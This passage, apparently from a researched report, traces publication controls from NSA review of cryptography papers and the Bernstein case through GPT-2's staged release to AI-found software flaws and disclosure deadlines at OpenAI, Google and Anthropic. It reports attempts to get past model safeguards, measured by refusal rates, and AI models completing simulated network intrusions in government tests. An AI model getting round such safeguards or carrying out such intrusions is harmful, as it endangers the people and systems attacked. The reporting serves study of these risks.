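5. The author could still refuse. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the outcome.

The surviving figures suggest that the NSA seldom objected. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers submitted by 1982 and Landau counts 35, but both say the agency raised problems with two. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500. The NSA had stopped giving precise figures by then and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work at the agency's request. In 1994 the ACM found that the system, which had begun as a two-year trial, was still running, with no long-term chilling effect on research.

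The NSA may have objected to so few papers because it was good at identifying the few that mattered. But authors with the most sensitive results may also have kept them from the agency or avoided the subject, and Landau reports that some computer scientists found voluntary submission chilling. Outsiders cannot check whether the agency's objections were justified without seeing the original manuscripts and its reasons.

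The small size of the field and the NSA's expertise also helped the review system work. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through, since a journal would be considering it at the same time. A researcher with such a result would also have had the most to lose by agreeing to withhold it.

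### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the proposal. In a minority report, he opposed any restraint on publication. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also thought that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the report to argue for government controls. He considered electronic spying on poorly protected businesses a greater threat to the country than published cryptography.

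He had explained the first objection to Congress in 1980. He said that cheap microprocessors and modern programming languages let someone turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight, and that many areas of theoretical computer science bore directly on cryptography. Inman conceded at the same hearing that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult.

A dispute later that year supported Davida. The NSA objected to parts of a grant proposal that Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, had sent to the NSF, and offered to fund the work instead. According to his colleague Ronald Rivest, Adleman studied what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his results. The NSF funded him in December 1980, but required him to report any results that might need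 to be classified and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them.

Davida's fear of compulsory review did not come true for papers, but inventors who applied for patents still risked secrecy orders. In July 1986 three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. In its simplest form, a cardholder chooses a secret number s and publishes v = 1/s², in arithmetic that wraps around at a large number n whose factors nobody knows. Each check has three steps:

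- The cardholder picks a random number r and sends x = r².
- The shop asks at random for either r or r × s.
- The cardholder sends the answer, y. The shop checks that y² = x if it asked for r, or that y²v = x if it asked for r × s.

An impostor who does not know s can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they would pass 20 checks in a row about once in a million attempts. The shop learns nothing that would let it impersonate the cardholder later.

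In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir to keep their zero-knowledge identification scheme secret. They had already presented it at universities in three parts of the world and at two large conferences. Several American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, whose cryptologists knew the work. The government withdrew the order within two days, and Shamir later thanked the NSA for its help behind the scenes.

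Davida, Nicolai and the three Israelis had all invented ways to protect information, and in each case the invention or the techniques behind it were already public. A literature search would have shown this without any difficult judgement about the line between mathematics and security.

### What civilian cryptography gained

A 1981 report for the NTIA listed electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records among the civilian uses that needed ever better cryptography. Much of this cryptography came from published research. By 1991, companies including Apple, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft had bought RSA's digital-signature technology.

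Outside criticism also improved a government standard. In 1991 NIST proposed an NSA-designed signature scheme that fixed the key length at 512 bits. Published work had already suggested that this length offered only marginal security. After public criticism, NIST allowed keys of up to 1,024 bits, and it adopted the standard in 1994.

Matthew Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories then found a flaw in Clipper, an encryption chip that the NSA had designed around a secret algorithm. Each chip attached a coded field to its messages so that police with legal authority could recover the key. Blaze found a way to send a false field that other Clipper devices would accept, which prevented police from doing so. The flaw did not expose users' messages, and the ACM doubted that his method would work on the secure telephones then in use. Still, his work showed that outsiders could find a fault in a system that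 the NSA had designed in secret.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977, is better evidence for the NSA's side. IBM designed the cipher, and the NSA recommended changes, including a shorter key that critics considered too weak. IBM said at the time that the NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, said in 1994 that IBM had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attack that tracks how small differences between messages affect their encrypted forms. The designers had strengthened DES against it and kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990.

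For about 13 years, DES users had protection against an attack that the public did not know existed. Withholding the method helped those users, but the designers of other ciphers could not deliberately protect against the attack, so their ciphers could resist it only by chance.

Inman later thought he should have worried less about academic cryptography. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying that he would have taken an interest in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

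### Bernstein v. United States

The government had more success controlling products than papers, because companies needed a licence to export encryption. Software was hard to classify as one or the other. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a scientific paper, as source code (the text that a programmer writes) and as instructions in plain English, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. In June 1992 he submitted the code and papers to the State Department, which told him he needed a licence.

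Bernstein built Snuffle from a hash function, which turns any input into a short, scrambled number. The export rules did not restrict hash functions, since they do not encrypt messages by themselves. His paper showed how a short program could turn one into a cipher, which the government treated as a weapon.

Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled in his favour. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The majority held that the First Amendment protected Bernstein's code as speech because people could read it and learn from it, even though a computer could also run it. Judge Thomas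 Nelson dissented because he saw encryption code mainly as a tool. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but found merit in the dissent, according to the Internet Library.

The majority objected that the licensing system required government permission before publication while giving officials almost unlimited discretion and guaranteeing neither a prompt decision nor adequate review by a court. Twenty years earlier Inman had said that any limits on publishing cryptography should have clear criteria and judicial review. The judges did not rule out all restrictions, and their reasoning about source code did not automatically extend to compiled programs, which only a machine can readily read.

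The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The larger panel never decided the case, because the government relaxed its rules on published source code in January 2000. Lawyers can still borrow Fletcher's reasoning to challenge the restrictions on AI cryptography research reported in 2026, but they would be relying on a withdrawn opinion. It would be even less useful to a researcher whose employer chose to withhold a result, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

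## GPT-2 and the limits of the comparison with software bugs

In February 2019 OpenAI, a private company, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version on security grounds. It described the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Security researchers use "responsible disclosure" to mean the coordinated disclosure of flaws, but GPT-2 was a program that wrote fairly convincing English, not a flaw in anyone's product.

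### The staged release

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version has about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit but could do badly on technical ones. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could also write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

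OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. In February it published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It held back the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights. It said it was not sure this was the right decision, and that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems would mean.

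In May it adopted a plan to release larger models one at a time and watch what people did with each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public model | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
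| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

Older accounts call the two smallest models 117M and 345M because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, as Hugging Face's *GPT2-1.5b LLM* notes. Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with selected partners, much as coordinated disclosure begins by telling a vendor privately about a bug so that it has time to fix it. OpenAI's partners, mostly university researchers, had nothing comparable to fix. They could measure how readily people believed machine-written news, but they had no equivalent of a software update to make readers more careful.

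### What OpenAI learned about misuse

The partners' results gave some support to OpenAI's concerns. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A propagandist would also throw away the bad samples, so the test is relevant to misuse, but it does not measure what the model could do unattended.

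To test whether extremists could adapt GPT-2, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. The models produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, though not that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts written by people and 10,000 written by machines, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 50,000 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the detector in this example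 would wrongly flag only 1,000 human posts.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is mildly reassuring about the smaller models, but much weaker evidence about the full one, which OpenAI had only just published. A campaign that used machine-written text well would also have been hard to notice.

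### How publication can help attackers or defenders

OpenAI and its critics both borrowed freely from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, compared publishing his team's text generator to publishing information security research. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, thought that both sides had adopted the field's conclusions along with its vocabulary. In security, publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines why this is so and whether it holds for AI.

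The offense-defense balance of a publication is whether the knowledge in it helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider two factors:

- Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. If they would have it soon anyway, publication adds little.
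- Absorption and application capacity is attackers' ability to use what they read. They have to come across the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack needs. A finished exploit needs almost nothing more, while a theoretical paper may need years of further work. Attackers can also learn from defensive research, for instance by studying a detector to find out how to evade it.

They list five factors for defenders:

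- Defenders too may already have the knowledge. A warning is valuable if it concerns one hidden weakness among many, but redundant if everyone can see how people would misuse the technology.
- Defenders too need the skill and means to apply what they learn.
- Publication may bring more people and organisations to work on a defence.
- An effective defence may or may not exist. This depends on whether a small change removes the weakness or the whole system rests on it, whether defenders can detect an attack and stop it in time, and whether the attack is simply too powerful.
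- Even a good defence may be expensive to spread. A company can change its own website in one place, but new locks require every building owner to act.

The size of the effect then depends on the potential damage. A flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website, whether publication helps attackers or defenders.

Researchers often argue that publishing their paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument and would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule conflicts with the marginal risk argument for open models, which takes other developers' releases into account. It is less convincing if another laboratory is certain to publish regardless, because the careful laboratory then gives up the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm.

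Publication helps some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who were close to finding it themselves, code helps less skilled programmers, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. A developer can therefore change the balance by choosing which parts to release, to whom and when.

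Their framework covers deliberate misuse and the defences against it. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so showing that a paper helps attackers more than defenders is not enough to justify withholding it.

### A browser bug and a text generator

Suppose a researcher finds a memory error in a popular browser that lets a malicious web page run its own code on a visitor's computer. Attackers are always looking for such errors and may already know about this one. The browser's maker probably does not, since its code contains many undiscovered errors, so a report would be useful. The maker employs programmers to fix such errors, and they may need to change only a few lines to remove this one completely. The browser will then update itself on most computers.

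If a researcher publishes the details of a software flaw after a patch is available, attackers can use them only against people who have not updated, and programmers elsewhere can check their own code for the same mistake. Publishing earlier gives attackers the same details while users have no patch to install. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore defend public disclosure of software flaws mainly once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

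GPT-2 differs from a software vulnerability on several of the factors. In early 2019 a government might have been able to build such a model for its own propaganda, but an ordinary spammer probably could not. Releasing the weights would therefore have made more difference to the spammer, who could run the model but not train it. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who worked on a similar model, pointed out in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that a propagandist would still have needed a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. That need shrank within months, as Zellers's own model, Grover, and one from Salesforce could both write an article to match a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge a line of research by the models likely to follow, not by the faults of the first one.

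Defenders had less to gain than the browser maker. The ways to misuse a text generator were fairly obvious, and the companies that most needed to prepare, such as Facebook, employed many AI researchers who could have built one themselves.

People trying to prevent misuse of GPT-2 also had nothing to patch. A text generator exploits the normally sensible assumption that a person wrote what one is reading. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar example in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising a colleague by voice is too useful a habit to abandon. A company could adopt other checks, but every other company would have to do the same.

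Detectors are a partial defence, and the attacker can often use them too. A propagandist can generate a thousand articles, run them through a public detector and post only those that pass. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, reports that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at *The Gradient*, argued there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that public awareness was a better defence. In his view, Stalin could rewrite history with altered photographs because few people knew that this was possible, while Photoshop did much less damage because everyone had heard of it. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion burdens readers and may lead them to disbelieve true reports as well. Zhang's argument also supports publicity more than publishing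 weights, because people can learn from a demonstration that machines write plausible news, and OpenAI had already provided one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does with published software flaws. Their argument is theoretical, with no measurements, and it depends on their view that AI mostly disrupts social habits, which are hard to change. It applies less well to an AI system that finds flaws in browsers, because browser makers can patch them.

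### The critics and the rehearsal argument

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya sorted the wider disagreement into beliefs about three things: how much harm misuse and secrecy would each do, whether withholding research would prevent much misuse, and whether more dangerous systems were coming soon. Many of GPT-2's critics thought withholding it would achieve little, while OpenAI's best defence concerned future systems.

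The attempts to rebuild GPT-2 are the best evidence on whether withholding it worked. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, trained a model of the same size on computers that Google lent to researchers. He announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but then decided against it. He explained in *Addendum* (2019) that, with OpenAI's help, he had also found his model to be much weaker than the original. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, where a lower score is better, it scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but made some different training choices.

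Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better, though they had never worked on language models. They adapted Grover's published code to train a full-size model that came close to GPT-2 on most tests, using about $50,000 worth of computing time. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights in August (*OpenGPT-2*, 2019).

OpenAI's delay therefore seems to have kept a model as good as GPT-2 from the public for about six months. That is longer than critics implied when they called replication easy, and Leahy's failure suggests that the missing details did slow people down. But anyone could download the Brown model from late August, so OpenAI can have prevented very little misuse by withholding its own for more than two months after that.

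The delay hindered other researchers. Zhang argued that others need a project's code to check surprising claims and to build on them without starting again. The Brown students wrote to GPT-2's developers several times to clarify details of the model and got no useful answer. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, noted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones, although sharing with partners reduces the problem.

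Cohen thought that withholding the model also held back defence, because large language models were the best tools for identifying their own writing. Grover is evidence for this, since it could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. Zellers shared the largest version with more than 30 research teams so that they could study attacks and defences. But OpenAI reached about 95% by training a different, publicly available model on samples of GPT-2's text, and it had published such samples in May. Researchers could therefore do a good deal of detection work without GPT-2's weights.

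Other critics objected to the publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and many reports then described an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web thought the headline should have been that OpenAI had improved its text generator. Briefing reporters in advance is normal, and OpenAI's own wording was more careful than the headlines, but the company still gained much attention from a danger that outsiders could not fully examine.

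OpenAI replied that it needed the practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, said that a field hoping to build far more powerful AI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and had almost none. He said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if there were no examples, OpenAI would have to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that a staged release did little for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

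GPT-2's staged release influenced others for a while. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs limited their own releases, and Leahy kept his model private partly to help establish a norm. But any one group could end the experiment by publishing, as the Brown students did. Shevlane's later thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, stresses that staged release depends on this kind of coordination.

OpenAI later became less sure of the rehearsal argument. In a 2025 statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it described GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "a level of caution disproportionate to [its] apparent power". OpenAI said it now preferred to release systems gradually and learn from each one. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting history, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy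 lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In May of that year, OpenAI said it was staging the release so that it could evaluate the effects of each stage before the next, which is close to the approach it presented as new in 2025.

### Crootof's case for shared norms

Crootof worried more about the lack of any agreed way to decide whether GPT-2 was dangerous than about whether it was. Few of the many ethical guidelines for AI mentioned that a limited release might sometimes be right. She wanted the field to settle its principles in advance, because a developer deciding under commercial or political pressure will tend to give more weight to immediate benefits to itself than to distant harms to many people.

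Her list of factors is broader than Shevlane and Dafoe's. She would consider who might be harmed and how, and how large, likely, imminent and lasting the harm would be. She would also ask whether it could be reversed, and whether the victims would learn of it and have a way to seek redress. She includes accidents and wider social effects as well as deliberate attacks, and the benefits lost by not publishing. The list covers more of what matters but gives developers no way to weigh a small chance of great harm against a definite loss to research. She also left open whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should decide, and thought that different harms might need different decision-makers.

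Crootof recognised that a company could use safety as a pretext for keeping a commercial advantage. She proposed that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise a weak excuse. OpenAI could do this for GPT-2 by publishing samples and describing the likely abuses without giving anyone the model. It is much harder to do for an unfixed vulnerability, because a detailed explanation may be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

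She also saw that caution has no obvious limit. A developer can publish withheld work later but cannot take back a publication, and nobody can foresee every misuse. If those facts were decisive, nobody would publish anything. She suggested building the assessment into peer review, research grants and legal liability. Later proposals for publication rules have addressed who should decide.

### Withholding a capability

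OpenAI was withholding GPT-2's general ability to write plausible text on almost any subject, which also made the model useful for translation, dialogue and help with writing. OpenAI could not remove the potential for misuse and keep these uses, whereas a programmer can fix a memory error without losing the browser's useful functions.

The delay also had no clear end, because OpenAI had no patch to wait for and had set no deadline. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Zhang had suggested that it commit to a release date if it thought a short delay was necessary.

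OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, it wanted to complete the staged release as a test case, and people found the full model only slightly more credible than the August model, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. But the May model scored 6.07, so comparing the full model only with the August one left out most of the increase since May. None of OpenAI's reasons was that society had become safer from machine-written text.

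Falling training costs would eventually have ended the delay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20, compared with the $50,000 of computing time that the Brown students had used. No laboratory could have withheld the capability by then, whether or not readers had learned to cope with it.

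## Software flaws found by AI

An AI developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software has to decide what to do about both the flaw and the model. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to decide only about the model, because the weakness it could exploit was readers' trust in written text, which nobody could patch. Software usually has an owner who can repair a flaw, so the AI developer can report it privately and wait before publishing it. But reporting one flaw doesn't make the model safer to release, since anyone who can use the model may find others.

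### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI introduced its outbound disclosure policy in June 2025 and updated it that September. Its systems had already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI got better at finding them.

The policy covers open-source and commercial software that other people make. It applies to flaws found by an AI agent, an automated test or a human engineer, and to problems that OpenAI's staff notice in products they use. It refers throughout to software, vendors and maintainers, so it is a poor fit for a mathematical flaw in a cryptographic scheme, which no single vendor can repair.

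Before reporting a flaw, OpenAI confirms that it affects security. The report usually gives the likely impact and the affected versions, with steps to reproduce the problem where possible. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system, and a second engineer reviews any finding from a colleague. These reviews spare maintainers from reading false alarms, but OpenAI can send only as many reports as its engineers can check.

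OpenAI reports flaws to vendors privately, normally through the vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting channel, and avoids public bug trackers. Internally, the messages go through a restricted mailing list. A member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and, if so, alerts the relevant staff. OpenAI can therefore protect itself before other users know about the flaw. Any company would do the same with a single bug, but the advantage grows if its models find thousands. OpenAI may also inform bodies such as CISA and their foreign counterparts without the vendor's consent.

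The policy has no deadline, but it lists the circumstances in which OpenAI may publish:

- The vendor gives explicit permission.
- There is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw.
- Contacting the vendor may be futile, for example because nobody replies.
- The vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action, or has not been diligent since receiving the report.
- Publication is essential to protect the rights, privacy, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users or others, or to protect the public interest.
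- The law requires it.

The public-interest ground could cover almost any publication that OpenAI thinks is a good idea. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy and says that nobody may rely on it. This flexibility is useful when a flaw takes a year to fix, but for ordinary bugs it removes the pressure that a deadline puts on slow vendors.

### Shorter deadlines at Google and Anthropic

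Google and Anthropic have moved towards stricter deadlines. On November 13, 2026, Google's Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with a simpler rule called "Full X" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 47. Under the old policy, Project Zero would have published 30 days later, on day 77. It would now publish on day 90. In 2028 it would publish on day 30, which is 17 days before the patch.

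Silvanovich gives two reasons for the change. Language models help attackers find flaws faster, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Models also help attackers work out what a patch repaired, often almost at once, so keeping the details private after a patch gives users a false sense of security. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over extensions or whether a bug is fixed.

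Google had already applied Project Zero's disclosure rules to flaws found by AI. Willis describes a 2025 trial in which Project Zero publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting each flaw. The trial included Big Sleep, an AI bug-finding project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind.

Anthropic announced its own change three days after Project Zero. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that older policies assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that two people would seldom find the same bug. Anthropic now sees more bugs found twice, though it gives no figure. How long secrecy is worth keeping depends heavily on this rate. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month, they have about a 14% chance of finding it within 90 days. If the monthly chance is 30%, the 90-day chance is about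 66%.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 days for others | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| Extra time | At OpenAI's discretion | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, and longer for exceptionally complex repairs | Only by a rare exception, which the team records publicly |
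| If attackers are using the flaw | May publish, with no set period | 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension | 7 days |
| Wait after a patch | None specified | Usually 30 days before full technical details | None |

Anthropic and Google disagree about how much a patch reveals to attackers. Anthropic plans to withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it. Google thinks attackers will have the details anyway. Silvanovich concedes that the assumption of immediate exploitation is imperfect, and a delay may still protect users from less skilled attackers. The delay also keeps the details from defenders who want to check their own systems.

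Anthropic also sets a shorter deadline for more serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw, so every flaw should have the same deadline. A single deadline works for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security. A developer that also reports minor flaws has more reason to vary its deadlines, because maintainers who can't fix everything should fix the most damaging ones first.

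Both policies allow exceptions for flaws that a vendor can't repair on this schedule. Anthropic says it will agree a timetable with the vendor in cases such as flaws in critical infrastructure or flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a delay if it would help to prevent widespread harm from publication. The team has granted five such exceptions in 12 years.

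Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a security company, found that 10 of Anthropic's reports had passed 90 days without publication and that 168 more would reach that point within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the deadline. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days and said it would then publish the flaws.

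### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic had good reason to hesitate before publishing these flaws, because most of those it reports remain unfixed. Its public dashboard covers flaws that its models found in open-source software between November 1, 2025, and November 2, 2026. The models produced 37,966 candidates, which *About this dashboard* defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has checked them. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

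Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by that date. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. The situation may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, since many reports were recent and patches take time to write. However, even when a project has patched its code, users may not have installed the patch.

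About 28,000 of the candidates had received no outside review, and Anthropic had not reported them directly either. The 94.2% confirmation rate may not hold for these, because Anthropic prioritized the candidates that looked most serious. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they have not yet had the capacity to report.

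Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports, nearly two-thirds, to maintainers without the firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. These reports may contain false positives, according to the dashboard, so volunteers have to do some of the checking the firms would otherwise have done.

Larger projects can handle many vulnerability reports. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. Linux has many developers whose employers pay them to work on it. A library maintained by two volunteers lacks that support, and a 30-day deadline doesn't give them more time to fix flaws.

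Vendors warned Google's Project Zero that short deadlines may lead maintainers to fix bugs that have a deadline before more serious ones that don't, and that maintainers who see no chance of meeting a deadline may stop trying. Google is reducing its deadline in stages partly for these reasons. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Pacing helps volunteer maintainers, but it means Anthropic knows about flaws that they have not heard of.

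Anthropic keeps a public ledger that makes this kind of withholding easier to check. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short number computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger can't show that an unpublished flaw is real or serious, and its dates come from Anthropic's own records.

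One of the flaws already made public was a critical one in the cryptographic library wolfSSL that let someone forge ECDSA certificates for any website. ECDSA itself was sound, so wolfSSL's programmers only had to correct how the library checked certificates.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found many of these flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. These organisations make or support software that much of the world depends on, and Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

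Giving the Glasswing partners early access to a model resembles coordinated disclosure, which gives vendors early notice of a bug. It had a better chance of working than OpenAI's partnerships over GPT-2, because the Glasswing partners could patch the flaws they found.

Partners initially had to keep their findings within the programme, even though other organisations might be running the same faulty software. An Anthropic spokeswoman said partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). Financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

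By October, Anthropic had combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and divided access into three tiers. The verification program gives approved security professionals a less restricted version of Claude. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. Wider access lets smaller organisations search their own code, but it also adds to the number of flaws awaiting a fix.

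GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave a small group of testers the full version and released a more limited one to the public, according to CADE's *OpenAI limits new Astra model after classifying cyber risk as critical*. This mainly restricted what the public could do with Astra, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's approach depends on safeguards that attackers will try to get around. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely.

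### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests what models can do when these safeguards are off. In April it had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

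The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier network's designers had planted a route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route and followed many recommended security practices. It was meant to test whether a model could discover a way through by itself.

AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, published on December 1. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, supplies the details:

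| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools as needed, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

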